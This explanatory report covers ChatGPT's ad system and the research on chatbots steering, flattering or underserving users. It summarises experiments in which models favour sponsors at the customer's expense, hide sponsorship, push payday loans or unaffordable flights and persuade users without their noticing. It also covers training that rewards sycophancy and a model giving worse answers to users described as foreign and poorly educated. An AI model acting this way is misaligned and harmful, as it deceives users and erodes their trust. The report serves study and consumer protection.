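ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive ones. OpenAI began testing the ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by October 21 it offered them in 89 countries. It promises that ads never affect ChatGPT's answers. Experiments with other sponsored chatbots suggest that this promise matters, because most models favoured a sponsor when instructed to and most shoppers didn't notice.

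### How the ads work

An ad usually appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system considers the subject and purpose of the conversation, the text of the ad, and the audience the advertiser requested. If the user leaves personalisation on, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. Advertisers never see the conversations and receive only totals, such as how many people clicked.

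The ranking of ads has become more commercial since the test began. In February, the ad most relevant to the chat came first, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by late August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI therefore has a growing reason to show ads that people will act on. It is also trying out new placements, including one that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports a test of another that appears while ChatGPT processes a request.

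OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics. Debt isn't among OpenAI's examples, and financial companies can advertise if they meet its eligibility rules. The woman with the broken car might therefore see an ad for credit below an answer about her loan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a chatbot can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive.

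Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. Since August, when OpenAI made ordinary free chats unlimited, turning ads off has meant giving up more. Go subscribers can't turn ads off unless they return to the free plan or upgrade to Plus. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, never carry ads, so a free user can ask a question about money there without seeing any.

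By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) lists Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan among the latest countries to get ads. Paying $20 a month to avoid ads is much harder on a typical income there than on a typical American income.

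### The argument for ads, and Claude's lack of them

OpenAI argues that ads let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents this as a matter of equality, because access to AI will affect whether AI "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". Advertising can make it profitable to serve people who would pay little, which partly supports OpenAI's argument.

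So far, though, ads have brought in little money per person. At the end of August, they were earning $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. The average was higher among people who saw ads, because OpenAI had introduced them in only about 40 countries. Still, advertising would have to earn far more per user to pay for much better free answers, and OpenAI could raise revenue per user by showing more ads or making them more persuasive.

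OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the idea of ads in ChatGPT dystopian, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described advertising as a key sticking point among AI companies, and Anthropic has chosen to keep Claude free of ads, as Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* notes.

Anthropic's decision to keep ads out of Claude's own app spares its free users a conflict of interest that ChatGPT's free users have to trust OpenAI to manage. But Anthropic must then pay for free use out of subscriptions and sales to businesses, which may limit how much it can give away. A travel company that builds a chatbot on Claude also writes its own system prompt, and can still ask the model to favour the airlines that pay it commission.

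### Ads beside answers and steering inside them

When an ad appears beside a chatbot's answer, the user can tell the ad from the advice. The ad may still do harm, for instance by leading someone to an expensive loan, but the answer can remain unbiased and might even include a warning against such loans. When sponsorship changes the answer itself, the chatbot recommends the sponsor's product or describes it more favorably than its rivals, and the user has no unbiased answer to compare it with.

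OpenAI sells ads beside ChatGPT's answers and promises that they won't influence the answers. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't alter or rank ChatGPT's responses, and that ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. In all the experiments described below, researchers set up their own sponsorships to test steering within answers or recommendations. None of the experiments tested ChatGPT's real advertising.

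New kinds of advertising may make it harder for users to tell advertising from ChatGPT's own answers. People can already message some advertisers through an ad, and in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Someone who asks an insurer's agent which policy to buy is getting advice from a seller, even if ChatGPT's own answers are still independent. She may not distinguish between the two when both conversations take place in the same app.

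### Which models favour a sponsor

The flight test by Wu and colleagues covered 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions in its system prompt to favour three sponsoring airlines. For a customer flying from New York to Mumbai, the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results. They worded the instructions as a request rather than a strict order, so the models were free to recommend the cheaper flight.

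Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The middle column covers a second test, in which the customer asked to book the cheaper flight and the model brought up the sponsored one anyway.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't say it was sponsored | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
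| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

Claude almost never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended reasoning, so its overall rate of 28% implies that it did so more than half the time when it answered quickly. This could matter for free plans, because reasoning costs the provider money. But extra reasoning made some other models worse.

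In the second test, Grok 4.1 Fast interrupted every booking to mention the sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 interrupted 88% of them. Grok also nearly always described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had chosen, while Claude almost never did. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, but the models misled customers by leaving out information that their instructions did not tell them to hide. On average, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and left out its price in 21%.

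These percentages depend heavily on how researchers grade the replies. When Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, they had three AI judges grade the same thousand replies. In the first test, the judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. In the second, two judges put the rate of undisclosed sponsorship at about a third, and the other put it at 5%. The large differences between models are probably more reliable than any exact figure.

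A model that handles one kind of sponsored product well may handle another badly. Wu and colleagues gave models a maths problem and asked them to promote sponsored study services when this was necessary for the user's benefit. All the models solved the problem, so the user didn't need the services. GPT-5.1 never mentioned them, but Claude did in 25% of replies and Grok in 47%. In the test on payday lenders, however, Claude did far better than GPT-5.1. A company that wants to run sponsored answers safely would therefore need to test its model on each kind of product.

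When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though some still recommended it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and often more than 90% of the time. A company could therefore add such an instruction in good faith and make its model's advice worse.

### Steering richer and poorer customers

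On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 57 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Claude. In the second test, some open-weight models promoted the sponsored flight more often to poorer customers. With reasoning on, Llama 4 Maverick interrupted 53% of bookings by poorer customers to mention the flight, compared with 31% of those by richer ones.

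In these tests, a richer customer might be a neurosurgeon going to a concert and a poorer one a fast-food worker dealing with a family emergency, so the models may have responded partly to the reason for the trip. Maier and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the customer's wealth as a number. It recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, about 70% when the customer had $5,000, and about 90% when the customer had $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The customer's wealth seems to have affected the recommendations much more than the website's commission did.

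Poorer customers could still lose a larger share of their income. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more than the other one. If every customer followed the recommendation, the average loss would be about $365 for those who seemed disadvantaged and $480 for those who seemed well off. Those losses equal 1.8% of a $20,000 income and 0.24% of a $200,000 income, respectively.

Some models also recommended flights that customers couldn't afford. When Wu and colleagues gave customers just enough money for the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials on average. When customers couldn't afford either flight and would have gone into debt to buy a ticket, the figure was 32%.

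### How people respond to a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether real people follow sponsored advice, which simulated customers can't show. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles priced between $3 and $10. The software marked a random fifth of the search results as sponsored, so a person who ignored the sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

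One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
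| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which is why most participants scored low. Only 22% of those with the ordinary persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it promoted.

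Placing sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chatbot, but what the chatbot wrote had a large effect. This suggests that a sponsor's position on the screen influences people far less than persuasion does, which is good news for the kind of advertising that OpenAI sells. However, none of the five versions put a separate ad below an independent answer, so the comparison with OpenAI's ads is indirect.

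The warning and labels were associated with a surprisingly small fall in sponsored choices of 5.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues recruited the people who saw labels about two weeks after those who didn't. With groups of about 400, the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points, but even then, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. People can learn from a label that someone has paid for a recommendation, but not how the payment has changed the chatbot's description of the alternatives.

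Changing those descriptions may have been the chatbots' most effective technique. They wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on the others, and they often described the unsponsored books flatly or added caveats. The more a chatbot did this, the more likely the conversation was to end in a sponsored choice. The chatbots also lavishly praised nearly every sponsored book, so the study can't show how much the praise mattered. They rarely made things up. An advisor could steer a borrower in the same way, without saying anything false, by explaining a payday loan in friendly detail and adding only that credit unions "can be slow".

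The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders therefore seems to reflect a judgment about harmful products rather than a general reluctance to sell.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. When they then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots and barely changed in the search group.

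The equal rates don't prove that steering is harmless. Participants hadn't read the books yet, and most preferred a dollar anyway. But the sponsored books were picked at random from results that matched the participant's request, so on average they were probably about as suitable as the rest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices, but not that they end up worse off. The loss is obvious in the flight test, but the customers weren't real. A study in which real people could lose money by following a sponsored recommendation would fill this gap, although it would be hard to run ethically.

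Salvi and colleagues also leave open whether people who know more about AI resist persuasion better. Regular e-book readers are probably comfortable with long texts, so the results may not apply to people who read with difficulty.

### A request that removes the sponsor

Users have some defense against steering. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message in the flight test. They tried four versions on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models.

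| Request added by the customer | Sponsored recommendations, open-weight models | Sponsored recommendations, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

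Asking for a table worked best, and only one of the twelve models then recommended the sponsored flight in more than 1% of trials. The request also worked better than changing the system prompt. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials without any added request, 26% when the system prompt told it to act only for the customer, and none when the customer asked for the table.

The two most successful requests also told the model how to decide. The flights differed mainly in price, so a customer who asked for the cheapest acceptable one had almost made the choice already. People usually ask for advice because they don't know what to look for. Someone choosing health insurance, for example, can't just ask for the cheapest policy, because it may not cover her medicine. The request to ignore sponsors is more useful evidence for such cases, because it worked nearly as well without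 giving the model a rule for choosing. Asking for independent advice, the most natural request, was the least effective.

Maier and colleagues didn't test any of these requests on payday loans, and doubt they would help there. They point out that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and conclude that only safety training can protect them. This may be too pessimistic. The woman with the broken car could ask for a table of every way to get $500, with the cost of each in dollars, and see that her credit card was much cheaper. But she would have to think to ask, and a sponsored model might leave options out of the table.

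Few people are likely to write such a request without being taught. A user has to suspect that the advice is sponsored, and fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the ordinary persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. She also has to know that her request can override instructions she can't see. People who work with AI or have friends who do are more likely to learn this, so the trick could widen the gap between educated and less educated users even though it is free. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching it in schools, which would help young people first. A library or debt charity could reach more of the people who need it by printing the request on a leaflet.

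Maier and colleagues also expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge, as they did for flights. That protection is likely to work best for standard products with a clear price and would do less for, say, a tenant who needs a lawyer.

### Free chatbots in actual use

These experiments show that one line in a system prompt can make most current models act against a customer's interests, and that the result is hard to notice. They don't show that ChatGPT's free plan steers people towards advertisers, and OpenAI says it doesn't write such instructions.

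OpenAI's own evidence for its promise is limited. It reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, and in August that these measures remained strong. But trust would also stay high if steering went unnoticed, as it mostly did in the book experiment. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers, because they have no access to its training data or methods.

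Outsiders could still test the promise by comparing the free plan with ads to the free plan without them, provided both run the same model. Researchers could open many accounts of each kind, ask for recommendations in markets where some companies advertise on ChatGPT, and count how often the advertisers' products come up. They could repeat the questions before and after a company starts a campaign. If its products became more common only in accounts with ads, that would be strong evidence of steering. Finding no difference between the two kinds of account would be reassuring but not conclusive, because OpenAI could favour advertisers in both.

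Shopping and travel assistants deserve the same scrutiny, perhaps sooner. Wu and colleagues name Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com among the companies that run them. The situation of such companies is closer to the experiments than ChatGPT's is, because they earn money from the products their assistants recommend, much as a commission-paid financial advisor does. Their assistants don't require a ChatGPT subscription, so rich and poor customers may get the same sponsored advice. But a Plus subscriber can check that advice against an AI advisor without ads, while a free ChatGPT user has to rely on OpenAI's promise, use Claude, or give up some messages.

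## Whether cheaper models flatter their users more

An advisor without sponsors can still serve people badly by flattering them. The evidence so far doesn't show that companies give their most flattering models to the people who pay least, a pattern that would add to inequality. Very small models do tend to give way to users more, but among the main chatbots, flattery depends more on the company and its hidden instructions than on price. In August 2025, OpenAI let only paying customers go back to a more flattering model.

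### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models after pretraining. A model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers to many prompts, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

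A model can learn to flatter without anyone asking for it at any stage of training. People mildly prefer agreement, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was useful or merely pleasant. The effect depends on how much weight training gives to approval.

Suppose the woman with the broken car says she has decided on the payday loan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If the training score gives accuracy weight *w* and approval weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 5 + 3*w* and the flattering one 9 − 5*w*. With *w* at 0.8, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 5.0. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.2, so training favours flattery even though accuracy counts for 40% of the score.

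How a company makes money can influence how it sets these weights. If it sells advertising, it can earn a little more whenever someone comes back or keeps talking, so it has a reason to keep whatever makes conversations pleasant. A subscription business has less reason to prolong conversations, because a subscriber who sends another hundred messages uses more computing and brings in no more money.

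But flattery may also help a subscription business by encouraging people to renew, just as agreeing with customers may have helped the Indian insurance agents make sales. At the end of August 2026, losing one Plus subscriber cost OpenAI as much as losing the advertising income from more than 240 average users. OpenAI therefore has a strong financial incentive to flatter subscribers if they want to be told they are right.

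### GPT-4o in 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Because several things changed at once, the case can't show how much the ratings contributed.

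Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The company followed the users' feedback and released the model. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

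In August the plans did diverge. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many people complained that the new model lacked GPT-4o's personality, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 it was back for all paying users, according to Willison (2025), who recorded both announcements. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to customers who were leaving. Free users couldn't select the old model, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) noted. (Scherr's audit of health answers describes GPT-4o as a free model until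 February 2026, which conflicts with this.)

GPT-4o flattered users more than GPT-5 did. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that ran 20-turn conversations in ChatGPT and rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy, up to a maximum of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. So OpenAI had moved free users to a less flattering model, while people who could afford $20 a month could pay to return to the more flattering one.

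If poorer people always got the more flattering model, the opposite would have happened. This is only one episode, and the version of GPT-4o that returned did not include the April update. Some people who missed it may have wanted its warmth more than its agreement. Still, the protesters got their way partly because they were paying customers who could cancel. Paying users can influence what their advisor is like, and they may ask for one that serves them worse.

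### Tests of recent models

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in about 390 simulated conversations each. An AI model played a user who sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. In the paper's running example, a team leader with no evidence of intent wants a complaint to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Another AI model read each conversation and judged whether the tested model had given in to pressure, weighed the evidence unfairly or given undeserved praise or blame. A separate set of 110 conversations tested whether the model acknowledged what the user was going through.

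The researchers ran everything twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt that put accuracy first.

| Model | Too sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Too sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Too cold, ordinary prompt | Too cold, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
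| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |

These rates come from conversations that the researchers wrote to provoke flattery, so ordinary rates are probably lower. The ranking doesn't follow price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, gave in less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ChatGPT reserved for subscribers in August, even though the researchers had built the test to favour scenarios that the DeepSeek model failed. GPT-6 Astra gave in about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is newer and larger, so the comparison can't show whether its age or its size helped. The test didn't include GPT-6 Luna, the current free model.

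Studies of open-weight models offer better evidence on size, because they can compare several sizes from one family. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models in several families were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user stated a wrong opinion. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score how well a text matches a picture, and found that the smaller ones were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. The significance level implies that this figure is based on only about six models. Klem and Peters note that an older study, by Perez and colleagues in 2022, found more sycophancy in larger models. Size doesn't seem to have a fixed effect, although the recent evidence mostly suggests that smaller models are more sycophantic.

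How often a model gives way also depends on the kind of pressure the user applies. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models 240 short moral dilemmas, let each model commit to a verdict, and then added one line from the user. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than in the same conversation without that line. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, the increase was 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 13 for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. When the user mildly challenged the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 5 points for GPT-5 mini but 22 for Haiku. Opus 5, Anthropic's largest model in the test, showed no increase in either case. But Sonnet 5, which is bigger than Haiku, gave way to a stated opinion more often than Haiku did.

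Either GPT-5 mini or Haiku could therefore be called the worse flatterer, depending on whether users tend to write "I'm fairly sure this is fine" or "Are you sure?" All the models that changed their verdicts did so most on dilemmas where their answers had been inconsistent from the start. Many personal decisions are probably of that kind. But Huang and Zhang didn't score the verdicts as right or wrong, so their figures don't show how often a change was a mistake.

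Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the widest comparison. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Astra. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the average hasn't changed significantly since 2024. Making models reason for longer shifted the results by only a few points, in no consistent direction, so ChatGPT subscribers probably can't avoid flattery by choosing a higher reasoning setting.

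Conlon and Schwardmann rated only first replies, which may partly explain why they found models so alike in this respect. In the longer conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

The most direct comparison of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's August system card. In simulated conversations that tried to provoke bad behaviour, 96.5% of replies from the free model, Luna, followed the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 96.1% from the paid model, Sol. On mental health, Luna scored 97.7% and Sol 98.1%. The card lists no test of sycophancy, and GPT-6 Luna has since done much worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of emotional dependence in teenagers. The August results give no sign that the free model flattered users more than the paid one, but they can't show whether that holds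 for the current models.

### The app and its instructions

The same model can flatter more in a consumer app than in the version that programmers use. Klem and Peters tested four models in both and collected 57,000 answers about quarrels posted on a Reddit forum. In part of the test, they used cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and checked whether the chatbot validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted a slanted account. In the rest, they told the chatbot each side's version of the same quarrel in separate conversations. If it told both people that they weren't at fault, it was siding with whoever asked.

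| Company's model | Sycophantic answers in the app | Sycophantic answers in the programmers' version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

DeepSeek was the exception because, in the two-sided test, it sided with both people in 82.3% of quarrels in the programmers' version but only 43.0% in the app.

Klem and Peters worry about a two-tier system in which people with technical skills or money get less flattering answers. But the gap they measured mostly separates programmers from everyone else, because rich people also normally use the app when they ask about a quarrel. Some of what they counted as flattery may have been ordinary politeness. They couldn't identify from their design what made the apps different, but the companies' hidden instructions are a plausible cause.

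In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the accuracy prompt cut sycophancy by 24 to 57 percentage points but made most models colder. For instance, a model would correct the facts but ignore the fear the user had just described. The researchers then wrote a third prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth, and tried it on four models. Gemini's sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 24.9% and its coldness from 5.5% to 0.9%, and the other three models improved similarly. The researchers had tuned this prompt by hand to do well on their own test, so it might work less well elsewhere. Still, a few paragraphs of instructions cost almost nothing to add, so if a free advisor flatters more than it has to, saving money on computing is unlikely to be the main reason.

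### What flattery does to people's decisions

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other half got a version that did not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

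They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less likely to make peace. The effects on judgment were larger in an earlier part of the research, in which 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict. Controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the results. Cheng and colleagues infer that anyone can be susceptible, which suggests that education or familiarity with technology offers little protection.

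This experiment compared two AI advisors, so it can't show whether people with a flattering advisor end up worse off than people with none. Conlon and Schwardmann could test that, because some of their participants made decisions without a chatbot. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owed. They said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

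The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it closed about a fifth of the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, who should have ended up further apart if they had simply followed it. The researchers had asked 249 experts to predict the effect on this gap, and 82% expected it to grow. On questions with a right answer, people's accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain.

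With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about as wide as among people who decided alone. So in these tasks, the extra flattery mostly cancelled the benefit of asking for advice but did not make people's choices more extreme. Losing that benefit still matters for someone who has nobody else to ask.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, and that they correct for this. Suppose the chatbot shifts its honest estimate, *s*, by *b* towards what the user wants to hear. A user who expects a shift of *e* subtracts it and arrives at *s* + *b* − *e*. She recovers the honest estimate if she expects the right amount of flattery, but if she expects none, her estimate is off by the full *b*.

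Their data fit this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less often. If poorer people have less experience with AI, the same flattery could do them more harm. But frequent users may differ in other ways. The experiment is also weak evidence of how less-educated people respond, because 59% of the participants had a college degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

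People may like the current amount of flattery and not want more, which could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether people like it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot in that study was already about as flattering as the average model on the market, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the market level of flattery with much less of it. If people do like the current amount, companies would have little reason to increase or reduce flattery on any plan.

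The studies also covered different kinds of decisions. Estimating someone's tax is mainly a matter of fact, but a person asking about a quarrel with a friend has more pride at stake and tells only one side of the story. Pulipaka and colleagues found the most sycophancy in conversations about family and friends, at 57%, compared with 40% for health, finance and law and 30% for science and technology. People who use an advisor mainly as a confidant are therefore likely to get more flattery than people who use it to check a bill.

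### Companion chatbots and household income

Companion chatbots are the clearest case of using AI as a confidant, and their use differs most visibly by income. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that 59% used ChatGPT, rising to 62% in higher-income households (those earning more than $75,000 a year, according to TechCrunch's *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*). Among teenagers from lower- and middle-income homes, 14% used Character.ai, an app for talking to fictional characters, a higher share than among richer teenagers.

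The difference is in the direction that people worried about inequality would expect. But about six in seven of the less well-off teenagers did not use Character.ai, and some who did may have wanted a game or a story and never asked for advice. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of all teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

These figures don't test whether people turn to AI when they have no one else, though Sharp and colleagues expect this and it is plausible. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of real people for serious conversations. Those teenagers may have had no one else to talk to, or they may have preferred not to involve their parents and friends. Differences between groups in app choice can also have more ordinary causes. A Pew researcher told TechCrunch that the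 racial differences in chatbot use were hard to explain, and resembled those in teenagers' use of TikTok and Instagram. To separate the explanations, a survey would have to ask the same people about their income, whom they could turn to for help, and what they discuss with AI.

### Income, product and preference

Product type predicts exposure to flattery better than income does. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the most and least sycophantic models differed by 38 percentage points, and new instructions changed one model's result by 57 points. Income affects exposure mainly through the products people choose, and the Pew figures suggest this effect is modest among American teenagers. Users' preference for flattery helps explain why it persists on both free and paid plans. A person's own preference would better predict their exposure if companies let people choose between more and less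 flattering advisors, as OpenAI briefly did for its subscribers.

Income may matter more outside rich countries. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that poor internet connections and limited computing power often prevent speakers of less widely used languages from using the leading models. They may have to rely on small open-weight models that run on their own devices, and the link between small size and sycophancy is strongest among those models.

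## When the same model helps some users less

Two people who use the same model can get unequal help. Details about them in the chatbot's memory may change its answers, and they may ask questions and use the replies differently. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus gave clearly worse answers when a short biography described the user as foreign and poorly educated. In the newest models that researchers have tested, such descriptions have little effect. The wording of a question matters more, and people often fail to turn a correct answer into a good decision.

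### The 2024 experiment with user biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who plays the violin, and another described Alexei, who lives in a small Russian village, mends old cars and writes broken English. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all with correct answers that didn't depend on the user.

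In one version, the biographies listed the same hobbies, used very similar wording, and differed only in country and schooling. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, educated | American, little schooling | Iranian, educated | Iranian, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
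| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell 26 percentage points with the biography of an Iranian with little schooling, but only 4 with that of an American with little schooling and less than 1 with that of an educated Iranian. GPT-4's score barely changed with these biographies, though it fell by up to 3 points with another set. Llama's score fell with every biography, and fell more with the educated American than with the one with little schooling, so any irrelevant text may have lowered it.

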